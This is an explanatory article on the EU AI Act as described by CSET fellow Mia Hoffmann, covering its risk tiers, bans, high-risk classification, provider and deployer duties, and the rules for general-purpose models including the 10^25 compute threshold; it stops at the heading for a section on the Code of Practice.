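# Mia Hoffmann on the EU AI Act and its risk-based approach

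## Who is Mia Hoffmann, and what law was she explaining?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its requirements depend on how much risk an AI system poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which officials call the risk-based approach. Mia Hoffmann, an economist by training, explained the law to mostly American readers between 2023 and 2025. At the time, she was a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington. Her main texts on the law are a primer from September 2023, an analysis of the final version, and an article on the Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how makers of large general-purpose models can comply with the law.

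Hoffmann has a bachelor's degree in international economics from Tübingen and a master's in economics from Lund. She then worked at the European Commission and at Bruegel, an economic policy think tank in Brussels, where she studied why firms do or do not adopt AI and how new technology affects the labour market. CSET says she was a fellow there from November 2022 to October 2025 and has been a non-resident fellow since. Tech Policy Press, an online publication that has published her work, says she compares approaches to AI regulation across countries and studies incidents in which AI caused harm.

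*What is holding back artificial intelligence adoption in Europe?* (Hoffmann and Nurski, 2021), a paper from Hoffmann's Brussels years, anticipates her later work. It divides the field into research, development and adoption, which Hoffmann and Nurski argued are often mixed up in debates about Europe's lag. A company that builds CV-screening software is developing AI, while a firm that buys the software for its own hiring is adopting it, and the two face different obstacles. Hoffmann and Nurski also tried to explain why Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 7 percent of European companies used AI while a Commission survey found 42 percent. They mainly blamed the response rates, which averaged 74 percent for Eurostat and 7 percent for the Commission, whose few respondents were probably the firms already using AI. They attributed the rest of the gap to different lists of what counts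 as AI, and urged the EU to adopt a standard definition. In their summary, they listed regulation among the constraints on firms that policymakers should ease. Hoffmann came to the AI Act from studying companies that use AI, and had no background in rights law.

CSET introduced Hoffmann to its readers as its "resident EU expert". Its usual subjects are American and strategic, such as the US government's AI Action Plan, Chinese AI, Pentagon procurement and orbital debris. The EU AI Act is relevant to its American readers because it binds American firms that sell AI in Europe, and few Americans know the institutions behind it. Kaminski and Selbst (2026) gave much the same reasons for writing *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* for US lawyers. They noted that the Act relies on institutions "unfamiliar to many in the United States", yet could influence lawmaking and business practice far beyond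 Europe.

### How the EU made the law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts proposals for EU laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, each work out their own amendments, and both must approve the same final text. They usually negotiate that text in closed talks called a trilogue, which resemble a conference committee of the US House and Senate, except that the executive also takes part. The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that binds companies and public bodies in every member state directly, without national parliaments passing their own versions.

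The Commission published its proposal in April 2021. The Council settled its position in December 2022, Parliament followed in 2023, and negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. The agreement fixed the main terms, but officials still had to turn them into legal text and both chambers had to vote. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council did so on 21 May. *One Step Closer* (2024), a note to clients from the law firm Sidley, describes the Council's approval as the last stage of the legislative process. The Act was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force twenty days later.

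Hoffmann speaks of "more than five years" of lawmaking and negotiation. The Act entered into force a little over three years after the Commission proposed it, so her figure must include the earlier policy papers and consultations.

The law's duties for companies begin to apply in stages, originally set at 6 to 36 months after entry into force. A 2026 amendment has moved the last stage to August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026.

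### What Hoffmann wrote, and what was still open

CSET (2023) published Hoffmann's primer on 26 September 2023, in the middle of the trilogue, when three versions of the Act were under negotiation. She described what they had in common and some of their differences. All three sorted AI systems into tiers of risk and put most of the burden on the upper tiers. The negotiators had yet to agree on which systems to ban, which to call high-risk, how to treat the large models behind chatbots, who would enforce the law, and what she called "the not-so-simple question of definitions". She correctly expected a deal by the end of the year and adoption before the European elections of June 2024.

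On 4 January 2024, Hoffmann added a note at the top of the primer. The deal on the AI Act was four weeks old, but the compromise text was not yet public, so she could report little beyond the outline of new rules for general-purpose models. She left the rest of the primer unchanged, calling it a useful summary, so it still describes the drafts of September 2023. Her next text covers the law that Parliament and Council adopted.

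CSET published Hoffmann's *The Finalized EU AI Act* on 1 August 2024, the day the law entered into force. "Even though the law has been written, it is far from final," she warned. She wrote that many provisions stayed vague because the last deliberations ran up against the June elections. This left the Commission to supply the detail in secondary legislation, the more specific rules that it issues under the authority of a law.

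Haste can explain only some of this. Ten months earlier, before the final rush, Hoffmann had pointed out in her CSET primer that the Act leaves it to Europe's standards organisations to work out what "accurate enough" or "fair enough" means in practice. EU product law has worked this way for decades, with legislators setting general requirements and engineers writing the specifications. Some of the vagueness she met in 2024 was deliberate, and more time to negotiate would not have removed it.

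In March 2025, Hoffmann and Owen J. Daniels wrote an op-ed for Tech Policy Press about the politics around the law. *Out of Balance* (2025), CSET's notice announcing the op-ed, describes its theme as the EU's "shifting stance on regulation" and the possible effects on the rest of the world.

Her last main text on the Act is *AI Safety under the EU AI Code of Practice*, which CSET (2025) published on 30 July 2025. The Commission had released the Code on 10 July, and the duties it spells out were to apply from 2 August. When the article appeared, the Code's contents were settled, but its formal approval and the full list of companies willing to sign were still to come. Everything she wrote on the Act as a resident fellow at CSET, including this article, predates the 2026 amendment.

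### What the law is for

In her CSET primer, Hoffmann explains that the Act's official purpose is to serve the EU's single market by setting the same standards for AI in every member state. She says that in practice it is the first comprehensive regulation of AI's risks, with duties that protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

The EU framed its law on facial recognition and hiring software as a market measure because it can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. They give it a broad power to remove differences between national laws that get in the way of trade. Similarly, the US Congress rested the Civil Rights Act of 1964 largely on its power over interstate commerce. The market basis also fits the way the EU law works. Kaminski and Selbst describe the Act as structured on Europe's product safety regime, under which a manufacturer of toys or medical devices must show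 that its goods meet common requirements before it sells them.

Hoffmann drew her contrast while the Act was still a draft, and it is less clear in the final text. Article 1 of the adopted law lists protecting health, safety and fundamental rights among the law's purposes, along with the single market and support for innovation. The Council of the EU's *AI Act* (2024), the press release on its May vote, also lists respect for fundamental rights alongside the uptake of trustworthy AI and the aim to "stimulate investment and innovation". Hoffmann's summary leaves out the aim of promoting AI, which is a little surprising given that her work at Bruegel was on why European firms were slow to adopt it.

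Hoffmann's word "comprehensive" is needed for accuracy. The European Commission's *AI Act* page omits it and calls the Act "the first-ever legal framework on AI", which is too strong, since China's rules for generative AI services had already taken effect in August 2023. Those rules cover only one kind of AI, while the European law was the first to cover nearly all kinds at once.

The AI Act did not have to cover every problem that AI raises, because the EU already had other digital laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with personal data. The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and how they moderate content, and the Digital Markets Act covers the market power of the largest ones. Hoffmann writes that the AI Act leaves data protection, platforms and content moderation to these laws, and that by building on them the EU avoids a "one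 law fixes all" approach to a new technology. This is one of the few clearly favourable judgments in the primer, though she immediately grants that the interplay between the laws "poses its own challenges".

The AI Act overlaps with other EU laws more than her summary suggests. The primer reports that Parliament wanted to classify the recommender systems of large platforms, the software that picks what appears in a social media feed, as high-risk AI. That would have extended the Act into an area covered by the Digital Services Act, but the final list of high-risk uses does not include these systems. The 2024 text does address data protection, allowing providers of high-risk systems, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. For a company, this mostly means that several laws apply together. An employer that screens applicants with AI has to comply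 with the GDPR for their data and the AI Act for the system.

### Whom the law covers

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It may also adapt after release. This definition matches those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and the White House's October 2023 executive order on AI, according to CSET's analysis of the final law. Hoffmann called the match "a small yet noteworthy step of convergence", and her trouble with the 2021 surveys may explain why she cared about it. The match with the American order ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

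Most duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. With the CV-screening software, the provider is the company that sells it and the deployer is the employer that runs applications through it. Hoffmann and Nurski had drawn much the same distinction between development and adoption. Hoffmann usually writes "developer" instead of "provider", which is easier for American readers but slightly too narrow, because a company that commissions a system from someone else and sells it under its own name is also a provider.

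Hoffmann reports that the Act applies when a system or its output is on the EU market or in use there, wherever the developer or deployer is based. Because the Act covers output, companies can't avoid it simply by running their systems outside the EU. If a firm in Ohio runs its software on servers there and sends a ranking of job candidates to an employer in Dublin, the Act applies because the ranking is used in the EU, even though the software never enters it.

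Hoffmann lists three broad exceptions in the final law: AI for military, defence or national security purposes, AI for scientific research, and AI that individuals use for personal, nonprofessional ends. In her September 2023 list, the third exception was free and open-source software, not personal use. The military exception was certain by then, but the national security one was still under negotiation. By August 2024 she had moved open source into its own section, since the final law relieves it of many duties but not all. Lawyers may still treat it as a matter of scope, as Hoffmeister does in *The Dawn of Regulated AI*, because the provision is in Article 2, which sets out what the Act covers.

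Each of the three exceptions is narrower in the law than in Hoffmann's short list. The first covers only systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so a surveillance tool for both the army and the police falls under the Act. Hoffmann used the word "exclusively" in the primer but dropped it a year later. The research exception covers laboratory work and systems built solely for science, but not a product that is developed from the research and sold. The personal-use exception frees private individuals from a deployer's duties, though the company whose chatbot they use at home still has duties as a provider.

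Hoffmann also points out that the Act does not apply to EU developers who export their technology for use outside the 27 member states. A company may therefore build and sell abroad a system whose use the EU forbids at home. For example, the Act bans social scoring, the rating of people by their social behaviour, but a firm in Lyon could develop a scoring system for a government on another continent without breaching it. This is possible because the bans cover selling a system in the Union, putting it into service there or using it there, and a pure export business does none of these.

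She describes this as a notable feature but doesn't judge it. Burns (2024) was blunter. *The Real “Brussels Effect” and Responsible Global Use of AI* used the common term for the worldwide influence of EU rules to criticise the Act, and warned that exports of dangerous AI from Europe could further damage democracy in the Global South. Hoffmann's statement that producing and exporting such systems "is not prohibited" is right about the AI Act but too broad for EU law as a whole. The EU's 2021 export-control regulation requires a licence to export some surveillance technology, including where the buyer may use it for repression, so it could cover some of the systems that the AI Act allows companies to export.

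## How does the Act sort AI by risk, and what must high-risk systems do?

Both of Hoffmann's CSET guides to the Act describe four levels of risk. The Act bans practices that pose an "unacceptable" risk and allows high-risk systems only on strict conditions. Systems on the third level, such as chatbots and image generators, are mainly subject to transparency rules. Providers must make AI-generated content identifiable, for instance with a watermark, and people must be told when they are dealing with an AI. All other systems are minimal-risk. Hoffmann says that most AI systems belong to this level and gives spam filters as an example.

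Hoffmann called the third level "limited" risk in 2023 and "transparency risk" in 2024. The later name is clearer, since the level requires transparency and the risk is not always small. The final law has separate rules for general-purpose models, so in 2024 she also applied the four levels only to what she called "single-purpose AI", whose risk depends on its use.

Kaminski and Selbst count three risk levels and compare them to a traffic light, with everything below high-risk on green. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, count five because they include general-purpose models. The counts differ because the Act contains several sets of rules but no official ranking of levels, and one system can fall under more than one set. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, treats it as high-risk elsewhere, and requires deployers to tell the people exposed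 to it. Hoffmann's 2023 primer mentioned that categories could overlap, but her 2024 article places emotion recognition at the transparency level without adding that it is also listed as high-risk. A shop owner who relied on the article might think that the Act allows scanning customers' moods as long as there is a notice at the door.

She also writes that minimal-risk systems are "not subject to any requirements". This is nearly right, but Article 4 requires all providers and deployers to attend to their staff's AI literacy. The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, reduced this duty to taking measures that support AI literacy.

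### The nine bans

Hoffmann wrote that the three drafts of 2023 agreed on banning manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, and social scoring. She described a ban on live facial recognition in public as an addition that Parliament wanted. According to Smuha and Yeung, however, the Commission had already proposed that ban in 2021 with three exceptions, which Parliament tried to remove and the negotiators restored. Parliament did add four new bans, bringing the total to the eight that Hoffmann listed in 2024. All eight have applied since February 2025.

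She notes exceptions to four of the eight. The definitions of most of the others also contain limits that her short list leaves out.

| Banned practice | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive techniques | Only if they materially distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting age, disability, or social or economic situation | The same test of distortion and harm |
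| Social scoring | Only if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Untargeted scraping of faces from the web or CCTV for recognition databases | None |
| Emotion recognition at work and in education | Medical and safety uses stay legal |
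| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling lawfully acquired data, and some police work, stay legal |
| Live remote biometric identification by police in public places | Legal when searching for victims, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or finding suspects in listed serious crimes, normally with prior authorisation from a court or independent authority |

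Some banned practices closely resemble ones on the high-risk list. The Act bars police from identifying faces live in a crowd outside the three exceptions, but lets them search recorded footage afterwards under the high-risk rules. Kaminski and Selbst expect a "cliff effect", in which companies work hard to stay just on the legal side. Smuha and Yeung worry more about the exceptions, because a state that wants to use them must first install cameras, and may later find other uses for those cameras.

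Since 2 December 2026, a ninth ban has covered AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added these as two separate points, which the European Commission counts as one ban. According to the regulation's preamble, the spread of "nudification" apps had made an explicit ban urgent.

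The ninth ban works differently from the others. According to the legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks it by selling a system that is intended to produce such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes and lacks reasonable safeguards. An ordinary image generator can therefore be illegal because its filters are poor. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to produce such material. Where national law allows it, police can still handle the material in an investigation and testers can check a system's safeguards. The Act exempts private individuals from deployers' duties, so making such images at home is mostly a matter for criminal law.

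Kaminski and Selbst praised bans because they leave little to interpret. That is true of the ban on scraping faces, but much less true of the new ban, which requires authorities to decide whether a company's safeguards were "reasonable and adequate". This standard does, however, let the ban cover companies that could otherwise say they never intended the abuse.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

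Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems, but companies don't have to meet them until December 2027 at the earliest. Hoffmann explains that a system can be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by safety regulation or because it serves a sensitive purpose listed in the Act.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two conditions for the product route. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU's listed safety laws, or be such a product itself. That product must also need an assessment by an outside body before sale. Software that guides a surgical robot could qualify, while software that recommends songs in a car would not. The 2026 amendment made explicit that AI used only for convenience, user assistance or better performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

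Hoffmann gives toys, vehicles and medical devices as examples. Vehicles are a poor example because the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to them or to some other products, such as aircraft and trains. The EU is supposed to write matching requirements into the separate laws for those products. The amendment moved machinery into this group too, so the Act itself now governs fewer products than when Hoffmann wrote.

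The other route depends on Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. Hoffmann counts 25 in eight areas, which matches the final text.

| Area | Number of uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | 3 | Identifying people at a distance |
| Critical infrastructure | 1 | Safety components in the water or power supply |
| Education | 4 | Deciding who gets into a university |
| Employment | 2 | Filtering job applications |
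| Essential services | 4 | Scoring a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | 5 | Judging the reliability of evidence |
| Migration and borders | 4 | Helping to examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democracy | 2 | Helping judges to research and apply the law |

An AI system used in a school or a bank is high-risk only if it serves one of the listed uses. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas if they are as risky as those already there, but only Parliament and the Council can add a new area. In 2023, Hoffmann said Parliament wanted to add recommender systems and systems for detecting and identifying migrants. The final list includes the migrant systems but not recommender systems.

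### The filter, and the university admissions example

Even a listed use may not count as high-risk. Hoffmann reported in 2023 that Parliament wanted listed systems to count as high-risk only if they also posed a significant risk of harm. Smuha and Yeung trace the idea to the Council, which had proposed in December 2022 that providers judge for themselves whether a listed system was truly high-risk. Parliament kept this self-assessment by providers.

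Under Article 6(3), a listed system is high-risk unless its provider can show that an exception applies. To qualify, the system must pose no significant risk of harm and do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare for an assessment. Hoffmann writes that under the final rule a system in a sensitive area "needs to materially influence the outcome of a decision or action" to be high-risk, which obscures the fact that the burden is on the provider.

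She also leaves out an important limit, that a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance, reliability or behaviour.

Hoffmann illustrates the filter with a university that uses software to extract names, addresses and contact details from applications and put them in a database. She says the software is low-risk despite the sensitive setting, because it performs a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) support her with a nearly identical case, in which software may extract data from applications, sort them into groups such as undergraduate and graduate, and flag duplicates, as long as it makes no admission decisions.

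Now suppose the software reads the grades and essays and ranks the applicants. Helping determine who gets in is a listed use, and evaluating each applicant from personal data is profiling, so the provider can't use the filter, even if an admissions officer makes every final decision. *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, published by the legal blog Data Protection Report in 2026, quotes the draft guidelines as saying that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports the same approach to hiring, where a system that heavily influences which candidates advance may be high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

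Kaminski and Selbst call the filter a "significant potential loophole". They fear that companies will put a person in the process, perhaps only for show, to escape the Act. The guidelines would close much of that loophole, since a person who approves a ranking does not change what the ranking is for. But they were still a draft in September 2026, more than seven months after the Act's deadline for them. Some cases are also harder to classify. A tool that summarises application essays could count as preparation, but if it also rates the applicants' motivation, it is evaluating them and the profiling rule applies.

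A provider that uses the filter must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but still requires registration. Both duties would therefore apply to Hoffmann's example of "low-risk" software, which extracts addresses.

### What the provider must do

The company that sells the ranking software must start with risk management. It must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. For instance, the software could mark down applicants from schools that rarely appeared in its training data. The company must then reduce the risks to an acceptable level and test the result.

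Its data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. Records from a small private university may not be good enough for software that a large public one will use. The company must also write technical documentation that lets authorities check its compliance, and build in automatic logs of what the system does. It must give the university instructions that explain the system's purpose, accuracy and limits, including how well the system performs for particular groups. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must reach an "appropriate" level, which technical standards are meant to define.

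The software must also allow human oversight, so that staff can understand its output, notice when something is wrong, and override or stop it. Hoffmann makes her clearest mistake when she writes that, outside law enforcement and border management, "two competent human supervisors" must review and confirm decisions based on a high-risk system. Article 14(5) requires this only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The exception for police and border authorities is also narrower than she suggests, applying only where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate. A university that uses AI to rank applicants does not need two reviewers for each decision. An American company that relied on Hoffmann's description would greatly overestimate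 the cost of using high-risk AI in Europe.

Hoffmann calls the quality management system the "cornerstone" of the provider's duties. It is how the company organises itself to comply with the Act, covering who is responsible, how staff design and test the AI system, how they handle data, and how they monitor the AI system after sale, including any serious incidents. The quality management system must work throughout the AI system's life.

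The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, which checks the quality management system, the technical documentation and the monitoring plans. For most uses in Annex III, including admissions, the provider does this itself. Biometric providers may do so only if they follow published standards. Regulated products follow the procedure in their own safety law. Finally, the provider attaches the CE mark, the label found on European toys and electrical goods, and registers the system in a database. Hoffmann's primer describes the database as public, but entries for policing and migration go into a restricted section.

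### What the deployer must do

The university has fewer duties than the provider. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, and ensure the data it enters are suitable. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs for at least six months. If a serious problem occurs, it must report it and stop using the system. It must tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. An employer must also tell workers before introducing such a system in the workplace.

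Kaminski and Selbst see a weak point in how the Act divides responsibility for human oversight between provider and deployer. The provider decides how much oversight the system needs and writes it into the instructions, which the deployer mostly has to follow. But the provider doesn't know how many applications each admissions officer has to read in a day. If staff are too rushed to question the ranking, good design and a clear manual may not help.

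The fundamental rights impact assessment partly fills this gap, because it concerns the actual use. Before using the system, the deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who may be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if things go wrong. Parliament wanted the assessment for high-risk systems generally, but the final duty falls mainly on public bodies and private companies that provide public services, and on anyone using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Hoffmann's list of whole sectors, including education, banking and insurance, is a little too broad. For example, a bank needs the assessment to score its customers' credit but not to screen its own job applicants. Since the 2026 amendment, deployers may reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment they prepare under data protection law.

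In her 2023 CSET primer, Hoffmann illustrates why use matters with two signature-checking systems, one for renewing driving licences and one for checking mail-in ballots. If both wrongly reject one genuine signature in a hundred, a driver has to come back with an identity card, but a voter may lose their vote, and a few hundred such voters could change the result of a close election. She writes that even a "well-working and technically safe AI system" may not be appropriate everywhere.

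However, the final Act probably puts neither system in the high-risk tier. Annex III excludes biometric systems that only verify a person's claimed identity. Its entry on elections covers AI intended to influence the result or how people vote, which ballot-checking software is not intended to do. If so, the Act would not require the impact assessment for ballot checks that Hoffmann used the example to defend. The Commission could add ballot checks to the list, since democratic processes are one of the eight areas. Until it does, the Act's fixed list does not reflect the difference in context that she wanted the law to recognise.

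### Objections to the tiers and the product-safety model

Hoffmann reports that developers choose their own risk category and mostly certify themselves. She doesn't evaluate this approach, but Smuha and Yeung criticize it, arguing that the Act hands critical tasks to AI providers "without adequate oversight or effective mechanisms for redress". A provider saves money by deciding that its system is not high-risk, and no authority checks that decision before the product goes on sale.

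The best defence of letting providers assess their own systems is that checking every system in advance would need far more inspectors than Europe has. A written and registered assessment also gives authorities something to examine, and they can demand the provider's reasoning and reclassify the system. This works for a company that openly uses the filter, but less well for one that decides its product isn't on the Annex III list at all, because that company has nothing to register and authorities may never hear of the system.

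The Act often requires an outside assessment where AI could injure someone physically, but it lets providers self-certify systems that help decide asylum claims. Kaminski and Selbst report that this has led European scholars and activists to doubt how seriously the law takes fundamental rights. According to the Act's preamble, existing certifiers have experience with product safety, not with these kinds of risk, so outside checks should be limited at first. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary limit. The Commission could address this weakness later by requiring outside assessment for more uses, but it is not obliged to.

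Both pairs of authors also object to treating AI as a product. Smuha and Yeung point out that most of the requirements concern technical performance, but the harm often comes from the institution using the software. A ranking system could be equally accurate for every group of applicants and still be part of an unfair admissions process that allows no appeal and uses criteria nobody has debated. Kaminski and Selbst add that reducing risk to an "acceptable" level assumes that some harm to rights is acceptable too. It is normal to accept some risk from a product such as a lawnmower, but odd to accept some violation of the right not to suffer discrimination.

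Alongside the AI Act, an applicant can still rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law, which give people rights they can enforce in court. The final Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions and lets them complain to an authority, neither of which was in the 2021 proposal. Product rules can also stop a faulty system before hundreds of universities buy it, while a lawsuit usually comes after the damage. This defense of the Act is strong where another law already covers the harm, but weaker where no single person can show a loss, as with software that slowly changes who gets into university.

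The tiers also depend on the provider stating in advance what its system is for. Kaminski and Selbst note that the Act is written for cases where one company develops AI and another uses it for a particular purpose. If a university uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants, the Act can treat the university as the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The university would then have to document training data it has never seen. The amended Article 25 requires the original provider to help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

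## Why did general-purpose AI need rules of its own?

Hoffmann saw early that AI without a fixed purpose would not fit the Act's risk tiers. In her 2023 CSET primer, she wrote that the Act's use-based approach "fails when confronted with" generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and with foundation models, large models that developers use to build many different products.

One language model can write a birthday poem, rank job applicants and explain a tax form, so the model itself does not belong to any risk tier, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) also observe in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. If legislators regulated only the finished products, a small company selling a hiring tool would have to answer for a model it did not train, like the university with its chatbot. Treating every model as high-risk because someone might use it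 for hiring would put the heaviest duties on software used mostly to draft emails.

The high-risk rules apply to a hiring tool built on a language model as they would to any other hiring tool, so it is a little strong to say that the risk-based approach fails for general-purpose AI. The approach failed earlier in the supply chain, where it placed no obligations on the company that trained the model.

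### Three drafts and a compromise

Hoffmann wrote that the Commission's 2021 proposal had no relevant provisions because the models had "only recently emerged". The proposal did require companies to disclose chatbots and deepfakes, but it set no duties specifically for model developers. OpenAI had already released its GPT-3 language model in 2020. Gstrein and colleagues report that the popularity of ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, surprised EU legislators.

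The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. It wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but left the specifics to later Commission rules and used a definition that Hoffmann called "fairly vague". Parliament, which voted in June 2023, had more time to react. It wanted developers of foundation models to register the models, manage their risks, control data quality and run a quality management system. Developers of closed models would also have to give companies building on them the information those companies needed to comply. Developers of generative AI would have to work against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Hoffmann noted that the drafts covered open-source foundation models even if their developers earned nothing from them, which the open-source community criticised.

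In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a deal on the issue in December, after a session that lasted 36 hours, according to Gstrein and colleagues. In her January 2024 primer update, Hoffmann reported that the deal also sorted general-purpose models into tiers. All would face transparency requirements on development, testing, energy consumption and training data. Those believed to pose systemic risks would also need model evaluations, risk management and incident reporting.

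Her outline was accurate, but it doesn't show how much Parliament had conceded. Parliament gave up registration and the quality management system for ordinary models, along with the separate categories for foundation models and generative AI. The three governments did not get self-regulation, but their idea of codes survived as a way to comply with binding duties.

### What the final law requires

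The Act defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into many other systems. OpenAI's GPT models are examples, while ChatGPT is a system built on them. Hoffmann's 2024 article for CSET refers to GPAI "models and systems" with systemic risk, but this part of the Act places duties only on model providers, and the use-based rules cover the systems.

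The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four basic duties. The provider must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it to authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of its training content, using an official template. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

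| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

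The open-source exemption rests on the assumption that anyone can already look up what the documentation would contain. Hoffmann stresses that a model must be "truly free and open source" to qualify. The provider must publish the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets others use, modify and distribute it. Published weights reveal little about the training data, so open-source providers must still provide the copyright policy and the summary. Hoffmann says they are exempt from everything else, but they must also cooperate with the authorities.

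Gstrein and colleagues report rumours during the negotiations that the open-source exemption was meant to favour European companies such as France's Mistral AI. They also argue that open-source developers already document their work thoroughly, so the duties would have changed little for many of them. The Act doesn't extend the exemption to the most capable models, so neither point applies to them. A provider can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can often remove the safeguards.

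Under the legal definition on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, a systemic risk from these models is specific to "high-impact capabilities", significantly affects the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on the model. The effect on the market can come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Using a model's help to attack one company is a crime, but the risk becomes systemic when the model gives the same help to anyone who asks and hundreds of products contain it.

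Hoffmann said that the final law regulates single-purpose AI according to its use and GPAI according to its capabilities. The European Parliament's research service describes it in nearly the same way. Her summary of the Act's structure is clear, but it needs two qualifications. The Commission can also classify a model based on its reach, such as its number of business users. And a company can face both kinds of rules at once. If OpenAI sold a tool for screening job applicants, it would have GPAI duties for the model and high-risk duties for the tool.

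### The 10^25 threshold

Nobody has an agreed test for "high-impact capabilities", so the Act uses a stand-in. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have them when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This is a total, not a speed. Engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

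Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly its weights, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when training corrects the model, which gives the six.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold of 10^25. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on the same data takes 1.8 × 10^25, so its provider has to evaluate the model and manage its systemic risks. The smaller model would also cross the threshold if its developer trained it on about 17 trillion tokens, although it would still be much the same kind of model.

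The formula also shows how the threshold can miss a capable model. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 30 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold.

Gstrein and colleagues find the 10^25 threshold "overly precise" next to the vague criteria around it. Prović, who works at the EU's AI Office, and Lisa Soder call it a crude proxy in *From Code to Compliance* (2025), a policy brief for the think tank Interface. They counted about 33 models above the threshold in July 2025, although the experts who drafted the Code of Practice wanted the strictest rules to cover only 5 to 15 providers. One provider can have several models, so the two numbers are closer than they look. But the gap will grow, because Recital 111 of the Act's preamble,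 reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's website, defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. That standard rises every year, while the threshold, still 10^25 in the July 2026 version of the Act, stays the same until the Commission changes it.

Exceeding the compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risks. The threshold is therefore more flexible than its critics imply, and more flexible than Hoffmann's summary, in which a model above it "is considered to pose systemic risks". Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Compute is also a practical measure because a company can estimate it before training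 starts, when there is no model to test.

In 2025, Hoffmann also wrote that the law defines GPAI models as those trained with more than 10^23 operations. The law defines them by the range of tasks they can perform, and she had quoted that definition correctly a year earlier. The number comes from Commission guidelines, which use it, together with the kind of content a model generates, as an indication that a model is a GPAI model.

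### The Code's safety chapter, step by step

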